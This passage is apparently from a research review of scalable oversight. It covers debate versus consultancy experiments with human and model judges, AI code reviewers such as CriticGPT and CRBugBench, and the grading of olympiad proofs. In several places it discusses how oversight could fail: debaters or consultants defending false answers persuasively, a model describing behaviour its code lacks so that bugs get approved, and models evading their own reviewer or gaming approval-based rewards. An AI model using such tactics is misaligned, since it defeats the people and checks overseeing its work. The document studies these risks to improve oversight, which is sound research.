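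The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to questions about long passages. Reading both did not make judges more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of rebuttals. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could look at the passage. They got 72% right after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 75% when they saw only the passage and the quotations the writers had picked out, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experiment had shown that the quotations by themselves raise accuracy, so they seem to have been the useful part of these debates.

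In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges completely. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, who could reveal up to 250 characters of verified quotation per turn. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. They chose the right answer after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between the two methods disappeared.

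A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference when the debaters were models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant on the same kind of question. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, such as by generating up to sixteen arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at arguing for the truth, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong answers. The judge in these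 comparisons was GPT-4-Turbo, so the finding is not direct evidence about people. But Michael and colleagues saw something similar with human judges, who did worse with skilled human consultants than with GPT-4. In their consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

All of this depends on verified quotation. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. For much of a model's scientific knowledge, there is no passage that a tool could check quotations against.

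### Debate with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than access to a text. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated on nine tasks, and four models of varying strength judged the debates. The researchers used two versions of GPQA. In one, the debaters could quote from an article, hidden from the judge, that explained the answer. The other had no article.

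When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. The benefit mostly disappeared when nothing was hidden. Across five such tasks, including GPQA, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy in which the consultant was assigned an answer to defend.

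In the more realistic open version of both methods, the model argued for the answer it believed, which was right 84% of the time on these tasks. Judges were about as likely to be convinced by a lone consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out for the best judge, while weaker judges were less accurate overall than with the consultant. Adding the second model could still be worthwhile for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

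This study had no human judges, which Kenton and colleagues named as a limitation. The following year, Salman Rahman and colleagues showed human judges debates about COVID-19 and climate change claims, and found that debate made the judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues note that people are likely to hold stronger beliefs beforehand on familiar subjects like these.

### Human judges and unfamiliar science

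In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, including mirror life, lab-grown embryo models, exascale computing and the imaging of black holes. They analysed judgements by 507 people recruited through Prolific. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. It had no source text that was hidden from the participants, who had agreed not to look anything up.

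Each participant first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that humans have, or have not, developed aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. Carro and colleagues called people who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous". The researchers wanted about equal numbers in each group. The split was often close to even, and where it wasn't, a script removed randomly chosen responses from the larger group.

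Participants then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up on the idea as unviable. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one, so people who misunderstood the topic would tend to choose it. After reading the debate, participants chose again.

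Balancing the groups matters because a judge's final accuracy depends on both what they learned from the debate and what they already knew. If 90% of judges start out right, 90% accuracy afterwards is no improvement, and few judges have mistakes to correct. With a mixed group, researchers can count changes of mind in both directions.

| What people judged with | Number | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
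|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, as were both improvements from voting. The related-subtopic result was not significantly better than chance.

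Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched away. This raised accuracy by sixteen points. Random switching at the same overall rate would have added about four points, because more people started out wrong than right. That leaves about twelve points attributable to the debate.

In consultancy, people switched much more often but became no more accurate. Sixteen of the 39 who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started out right switched to the wrong one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than after debate. This is roughly what one would expect if people follow the consultant whether or not it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a finding consistent with this from conversations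 with models. False claims were as persuasive as true ones to listeners who started with little confidence, and were relatively less persuasive only to listeners who were already confident in the truth.

Two further experiments added a discussion after the debate. Among 127 people who talked in small groups, accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. Among 105 people who talked with two language models, accuracy was 50.5%, 54.3% and 57.1% at the same points. Neither discussion improved accuracy significantly, but both made people more confident.

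### How much a score of 58% is worth

Chance on these questions is 50%. In the headline group, 53 of 92 answers were correct, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Pooling the three experiments in which people read a debate and then answered on the same subtopic gives a firmer estimate. Those 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. Their gain of ten points is smaller than the headline group's sixteen, but their final accuracy is clearly above chance.

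The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the significance tests suggest. The two groups finished nine points apart, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. They also started with different mixes of views. The consultancy group had 48 people with grounded views and 32 with erroneous ones, while the debate group was nearly even. The stronger evidence for debate is that more people switched to the correct view than away from it.

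The 65.3% should not be read as the accuracy of a new and better kind of judge. Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards, from sets of three people who had read the same debate. If each person is right 58.6% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the unweighted result. Weighting the votes by confidence changed the outcome for a net two groups out of 72.

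The result of a vote also depends on what the voters already believe. After weighted voting, groups with a grounded majority were right 86% of the time and groups with an erroneous majority 44%. The overall figure averages equal numbers of the two, so it would differ in a population where a misconception was common or rare. Individuals in the erroneous group, who most needed the debate, improved from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance. A developer who trained a model on their verdicts would, on balance, reward false statements.

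The table has no deference baseline because Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself could pick the true statement. But the five proprietary models they chose as weaker judges scored between 84% and 93% unaided, so accepting Opus 4.5's honest answer would almost certainly have beaten every method in the table. Debate is meant for cases where the overseer can't count on an honest answer, and showing that it works there would require debaters that are trying hard to deceive.

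These debaters were probably not as persuasive as they could have been. The researchers assigned each one a side, told it to win and forbade it to concede, but did not train it to persuade judges. Commercial models are also trained to be honest, which may weaken their arguments for false claims. In the supersonic debate, one side could cite Concorde's entry into commercial service in 1976, while the other had to maintain that supersonic flight had never reliably worked. A model trained against human judges might find a better argument or avoid the point altogether. Carro and colleagues accept that fixed, assigned statements test average performance and not the worst case.

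Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements used in the questions, drawing the true ones from specialised sources such as NASA. No domain expert checked the statements, and some look contestable. For example, they counted as false the general statement that 3D printing has not yet achieved the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might well defend. In all ten topics, the true position was that the achievement or progress is real and the false position was that it is not, so a reader who only became more willing to believe in new technology would also have scored better.

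The gap in knowledge was natural, but the ban on looking things up helped preserve it. Most of the statements concern public facts that a short search would probably settle, such as whether a telescope has confirmed an exoplanet. GPQA's questions are hard to answer by searching, but none of the experiments described here had human judges evaluate debates about them. Carro and colleagues say that their task is structurally simple, and that it is difficult because the content is unfamiliar, not because it requires long chains of reasoning. The result is therefore some evidence that debate helps people who lack facts, but little evidence that it helps people who could not follow the science even with the facts.

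Average accuracy was low, but people's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. An overseer is therefore more useful if allowed to abstain when unsure. Judgements made with confidence of at least 75 were 74% accurate, compared with 61% overall. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in their hidden-story debates, where keeping only the more confident 65% of judgements raised accuracy to 94%.

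### Whether weaker models can stand in for people

Model judges are cheap to use. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from models, about 150 for every human one. Much of the research on debate uses only model judges, including Elasky and colleagues' study of five pairings of models and judges. If model judges respond to oversight methods as people do, researchers can use them to try out many methods quickly.

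At first sight they don't. The table shows how judges who were not told what to believe changed their answers after reading a debate. The human row combines the three experiments, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
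| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Much of the contrast with people comes from each judge's starting accuracy, so it doesn't show that people are better judges of debates. Most of the models abandoned right answers less often than people did, but they had far more right answers to lose. A judge who started at 85% accuracy and switched answers at the human rates would have lost about eight points, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. This comparison is rough, because many of the people's right answers were guesses and easy to give up.

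Carro and colleagues tried to remove that difference by instructing the models to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained seven and ten points from debate, about as much as people did. The other three models barely changed on average. GPT-5.2, the best performer without instructions, fell from 17% to 6% accuracy when told to hold a false belief. A belief assigned this way may not behave like a person's. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to give it up if the debate offered good enough reasons, so the result partly measures how a model reconciles two instructions.

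Small open-weight models, which researchers can most easily train as judges, did worst. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after debate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each lost about ten points, though neither drop was statistically significant. Much of the decline came from a bias toward whichever argument appeared first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side opened and 42% when the false side did. Swapping the order and averaging, as Carro and colleagues did, keeps this bias from helping one side, but the judge still isn't weighing the arguments.

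Panels of models also behaved differently from groups of people. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement, presumably because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. When the copies discussed the question, they moved towards the majority view whether or not it was correct. Discussion helped only a panel of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas.

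Using a weaker model in place of a human judge seems safest when the judge's disadvantage is not having read a text, because a model that has not seen a story knows as little about it as a person who hasn't. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people outscored model judges throughout, but both did best with debate, then consultancy, then no help. On public scientific facts, a "weaker" model may know much more than the human it stands for. Before any debate, Llama-3.1-8B picked the true statement 74% of the time, and the human participants less than half the time. Such a judge is weaker than the debater but not much like the typical overseer. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study suggests that judging a debate may also be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly.

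Results from model judges are directly relevant to oversight that developers intend to automate, because the overseer will be a model. For oversight by people, models can help eliminate faulty designs and bad questions before an expensive trial, but they can't replace the trial. Trials with people also have to be larger than those run so far. Reliably distinguishing a method that leaves people at 50% accuracy from one that brings them to 60% takes nearly 400 people per method, and Carro and colleagues' main comparison had 92 people in one group and 80 in the other.

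## Code review, from short programs to large codebases

Programmers rarely add code to a shared project until a colleague has read it. The author submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A reviewer comments on it, asks for corrections and approves it, and the author then merges it into the repository, which holds the project's code and history. A reviewer who checks a model's code is overseeing the model, and so is a contractor who rates its code for use in training. Code is easier to check than most scientific claims in Carro and colleagues' debates, because people can run it, and a bug that a reviewer misses may later cause a visible failure.

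### Planting bugs to train a critic

As ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler, OpenAI expected the people rating its code to have more trouble spotting them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques for those raters. Training a critic raises the same difficulty, because a rater who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers got around this by having contractors plant the bugs.

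To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explain each bug as if they had caught it in review. In one example, a contractor changed a function that made a list of n separate empty lists so that it made n references to a single list, and editing one would change them all. OpenAI asked contractors to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Each contractor then ranked their own explanation alongside three model-written critiques. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in an automated evaluation, probably because raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to look for.

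For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. When the code contained planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of these bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the contractors who planted them had looked for bugs that a critic model would sometimes miss.

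Model-written critiques had a smaller lead over human ones on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, and the size of that lead is uncertain. McAleese and colleagues report that raters preferred the model-written critiques in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong. An earlier rater had also already found these errors, so they are easier for people to find than a random sample would be.

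The researchers also tested whether a critic could find errors that people had overlooked. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Raters who saw no critique marked down "flawless" answers that severely only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from persuasion, since the contractors had just read an argument that the answer was wrong.

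McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. If so, the model did better partly because it was more thorough, and more diligent reviewers might have come closer to matching it. The researchers thought some people could certainly outperform the models. Their contractors represented the typical overseer of ChatGPT's training, not the best programmers available.

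### Invented bugs and human editors

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and changing how strongly they favoured longer ones when choosing among them.

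In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, which would explain why the edited critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but were not, on the whole, more comprehensive.

Even so, the teams balanced being comprehensive against avoiding false claims better than the models did at any setting. In contrast, Recchia and colleagues' laypeople lowered their accuracy by checking a better-informed model. The contractors may have done better because they only had to decide whether a reported bug was real, which is often easier than finding one, especially for someone who can run the code.

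McAleese and colleagues suspected that a single critique might be much weaker than a longer exchange such as a debate. Elasky and colleagues have since tested this on programming problems, using test cases to determine which programs were correct. Removing the rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference, so the critic's first statement provided nearly all of the benefit. That statement helped in only one of the three programming pairings, in which Qwen3.5-122B wrote the code and the critiques and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged the code. In that pairing, the judge accepted fewer wrong programs without rejecting noticeably more correct ones.

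### Bugs from the history of real projects

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained programs. In a large repository, a change may look correct and still break something in a file the author never opened. Researchers have often scored AI reviewers on such changes by comparing their comments with those of human reviewers, which gives a model no credit for problems the humans missed.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 179 pull requests that people had already commented on. The model raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but the researchers examined 292 of its other comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful.

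Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, instead used confirmed bugs as the reference standard. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, appeared in October 2026 and contains 1,800 review tasks, each based on a bug that people had found and fixed. Of the tasks, 1,000 come from 98 popular open-source repositories and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

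Half of the public tasks involve bugs that reviewers caught before merging. The researchers found these by searching past review discussions for comments that pointed out a bug and that the code's author then addressed. The other half involve bugs that reviewers missed. To find these, the researchers took later pull requests that fixed reported bugs and traced the repaired lines back to the change that had last touched them. The last edit to a line is not always the one that broke it, so a model then checked whether that change had introduced the bug. The researchers inspected a sample of 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer.

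For each task, an AI agent receives the repository as it stood before the change, with all later history removed. It also receives the change and the author's description, but no indication that there is a bug. The agent writes a list of findings in order of severity, and three judge models vote on whether each one matches the known bug. The table shows results on the public tasks. The last two columns average the two halves of the benchmark.

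| Model | Found in top five: bugs reviewers had caught | Found in top five: bugs that got past reviewers | Found by the first finding alone | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 37% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 |

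Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of all bugs, counting both kinds, in its first five findings, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. The best Claude model of February 2026, Opus 4.6, had found 47.7%, so the score rose by 24 points in five months. Much of the gain came from longer lists, since the score on the first finding alone rose by only about six points. Opus 4.6 averaged little more than two findings per review, although five could count towards its score. When Yang and colleagues prompted Opus 4.8 to report more, its score rose from about 58% to 64%. Opus 5 also spent longer investigating than most of the other agents, so its longer lists may reflect more work as well as a greater willingness to speculate.

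Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. A reviewer could see the bug in the changed lines themselves in only 22.8% of the private tasks, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. Reviewers in the private repositories may also need more knowledge of the product. Models may also have seen some of the public projects, including later fixes, during training, while they cannot have seen the private code.

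### Why 71.9% is not a lead over human reviewers

Yang and colleagues write that humans alone catch 50% of the public bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. But nobody asked people to review the same changes under the same conditions. The 50% is simply the share of tasks that the researchers drew from bugs caught before merging. In that half, the human reviewers score 100% by definition, and in the other half they score zero. The combined figure follows from the same design:

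(100% + 64.2%) ÷ 2 = 82.1%

Human reviewers would have scored 80% on a benchmark with 800 bugs they had caught and 200 they had missed. Yang and colleagues report finding similar numbers of caught and missed bugs while building their benchmark, but those numbers also depended on how they searched and filtered.

The 64.2% is more informative because it is the share of bugs missed by the original reviewers that the agent found. Current agents can therefore find many bugs that get past ordinary review. But the agent also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so its abilities did not fully include theirs. The original reviewers may also have missed bugs because they lacked time, and the benchmark doesn't record how long they spent.

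CRBugBench leaves out bugs that no human ever found. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, but each task has only one known bug. The other findings could be real bugs that nobody had noticed, trivial complaints or false alarms, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. It also has no bug-free changes, so it can't measure how often an agent rejects good code. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate whether a developer who accepted all of the agent's findings would do better than one who checked them.

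Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct and a buggy solution for each of more than 700 short programming tasks and asked five models whether each solution met its requirements. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. These models are no longer current, but the result shows that asking a reviewer for more reasoning can make it more likely to reject correct code.

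The agents failed on CRBugBench mostly because they didn't recognize bugs in files they had opened. Across the models, they opened the right file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only about 8% of their actions involved running code. In one task from the browser-automation project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A model could exploit this to get its code approved by confidently describing behaviour the code didn't have.

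### OpenAI's reviewer in daily use

Developers must also be willing to read an automated reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The company runs it on every internal pull request, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did without them.

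Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms. They express the value of a comment as a calculation. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the further harm done by a false alarm. The expected benefit is

pS − V − (1 − p)F

which is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

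Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of harm. A comment about a bug that would take an hour to fix later is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take only ten minutes to fix, the chance must be above 75%. OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in the automated checks it uses in training, where it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible.

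Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers', so the response to AI reviews evidently varies widely. None of these figures measures accuracy. A developer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a pointless one because Codex can make the change in seconds.

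OpenAI also tested how many known issues the reviewer could find with different amounts of computation. The reviewer found fewer in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster as the researchers reduced the computation. Since the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, although Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. The test set contained only issues that people had already confirmed, so, like CRBugBench, it did not measure whether the reviewer could find new ones.

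Trębacz and colleagues worry that a model might learn to evade its own checks, and acknowledge they have no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in human-written and Codex-written code, and consider the results similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. The comparison would be more reassuring if they knew how many bugs each kind of code contained, because a low number of comments could mean either that Codex writes good code or that the reviewer overlooks its mistakes.

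### What developers do with an AI review

Even if agents find bugs that people miss, reading an agent's review may not help developers find more bugs. The controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite on this point had a discouraging result. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, all but one of them professionals, to review small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, from logic errors to misleading documentation. They analysed 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions.

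| What the developer started with | Median share of planted problems reported |
|---|---|
| The code alone | 50% |
| A review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4 | 50% |
| A review listing every planted problem, presented as automated | 100% |

Developers who started with ChatGPT's review reported more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They did not save time or become more confident. ChatGPT had identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers found few others. They kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, while developers who had only the code commented on a wider range of lines. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted their own.

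This resembles Recchia and colleagues' finding that people who read a model's answer first ended up close to the model's accuracy. But ChatGPT's reviews, which covered 42% of the problems, were no better than the developers', so the experiment did not test oversight by people whom the model outperforms. The third condition gives some idea of how a much better reviewer would affect developers. Those who received a complete list generally kept it, and so did very well. They would presumably also accept many items from an excellent but imperfect list, but the experiment does not show how often they would notice its mistakes.

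No newer trial seems to have given developers and current agents the same changes to review. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including whether they cause fatigue or excessive trust. Claims that agents now review code better than professional developers therefore rest on evidence from contractors who read short programs in 2024 and from bugs that past reviewers missed.

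### More code than people can read

A reviewer can fall behind a model without being worse at reviewing. Suppose a developer has time to read only half of the changes and finds 80% of the bugs in those, or 40% of all the bugs. An agent that finds 60% of the bugs in every change finds more overall, even though the developer is better at judging any single change. Fewer or smaller changes would solve the developer's problem, but better judgement would not.

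He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company had nearly reached that goal. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold by then, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

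| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did about as much detailed reviewing as before, but it covered a smaller part of the code. Although the percentage of reviews with comments fell, 21% of a total that has tripled is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

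The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Automated review may have replaced the missing human review, or the earlier human reviews may not have prevented many reversals. Developers also reverse only changes whose problems they notice and consider serious enough, so the measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

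Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at Microsoft and interviews with 24 others who had heavy reviewing loads or had used AI for reviews. Of those surveyed, 56% said AI-assisted programming had made it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% said it had made it easier. 60% said large changes had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. One interviewee said that code authors in a hurry want an approval rather than a review.

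Developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because developers with the most to review were the most likely to adopt it. Most respondents still said AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Both could be true if additional reviews took more time than AI saved. The survey recorded people's impressions, and only about 9% of those invited took part, so it can't show whether they found more bugs.

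Some of the difficulties in the survey do concern skill. In that survey, 40% of developers said subtly incorrect code had become more common, while 26% said it had become less common, and 49% said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team discovered only after merging it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers that covered both kinds of difficulty. Of these developers, 69% said line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% said they had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

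People who want agents to take over code review often combine the two arguments. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can consider a whole file, its tests and its history together, and review with the same attention at any hour. Working at any hour is an advantage of capacity. Considering that much context could also improve an agent's judgement, but the results on private repositories suggest that agents still struggle when a bug depends on knowledge of the wider project.

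To test whether a model's lead comes from skill or from reading more code, researchers could give developers a few changes and unlimited time. If the model still found more bugs, it would be better at finding them. If its lead disappeared, the developers had only been short of time. The CriticGPT study came closest to this test. Its contractors spent about 50 minutes on a short program and still missed bugs that the model caught. To test volume, researchers would need to give reviewers more code than anyone could read and let them decide where to look.

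### Turning code review into an oversight test

CRBugBench measures how well models review code. In an oversight experiment, developers would instead judge a model's work, either code it wrote or its reviews of other people's code. Many of the benchmark's code changes date from before models could write them, so researchers would need to collect new ones. Researchers also have yet to measure current models' lead over professional reviewers in large repositories.

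Code offers a better reference standard than most fields. Tests can show that a short program is wrong, and later bug fixes can reveal errors that the original reviewers missed. Neither can prove that a large change has no bugs. Researchers also increasingly rely on models to prepare the standard. Yang and colleagues used them to filter bugs and score reviews, and checked samples by hand. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but incorrect patches. One of those models helped classify the reviews, and no person checked the classifications. If a model that sets the standard misses the same errors as the model it is grading, those errors could go unnoticed.

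Review agents still make many natural errors. The best agent in CRBugBench missed more than a quarter of the known public bugs and a larger share of the private ones, so developers checking its reviews would have real omissions to find.

None of these studies tested an author trying to get bad code approved. Coding models already have some incentive to look successful, because developers train them with rewards for passing automated checks. An experiment could strengthen this incentive by training a model to win a reviewer's approval, then use hidden tests to check whether its code had improved or only become more convincing.

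Outside researchers could run such an experiment on short programs, where Elasky and colleagues have already used open-weight models as authors, critics and judges. It would be harder to run on large repositories. Yang and colleagues have released the public part of CRBugBench, but all ten models they tested were closed, and outsiders cannot use the private code on which the agents did worst.

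## Checking olympiad proofs

Someone has to read a proof written in ordinary language to check it, because it can't be run like a program. Mathematicians mostly agree on what makes a proof valid, and competitions have experienced graders and detailed rules for awarding points. All of this helps researchers establish whether a model or its overseer was right.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

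### How graders award seven points

Graders work from a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the gaps that lose them. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Contestants are given a polynomial that has n different nonzero roots and whose factors of a certain degree each have at least one coefficient equal to zero. They must prove that at least one root is not a real number. The standard proof assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

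| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to factors that contain all but one of the roots | 1 |
| Remove each root in turn to get n factors, each with a zero in one of n − 2 inner positions, so two factors have a zero in the same position | 2 |
| Show that removing both of those roots leaves a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and different | 2 |

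A solution with a flawed last step can get at most 5 points, and one that stops after the second step can get at most 3. Reciting theorems without applying them gets no points. Graders also have to credit valid proofs that use a different approach, so they can't use the scheme as a simple checklist.

Researchers often use a coarser scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defines 7 as complete and rigorous, 6 as almost correct with minor errors, 1 as mostly incorrect with some relevant results, and 0 as completely incorrect or irrelevant. Its human graders could still give any score from 0 to 7.

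A correct final answer may earn very few points. One 2024 IMO problem asked for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only one is a = b = 1, which a contestant could guess by trying small numbers. Nearly all the work is in ruling out every other pair.

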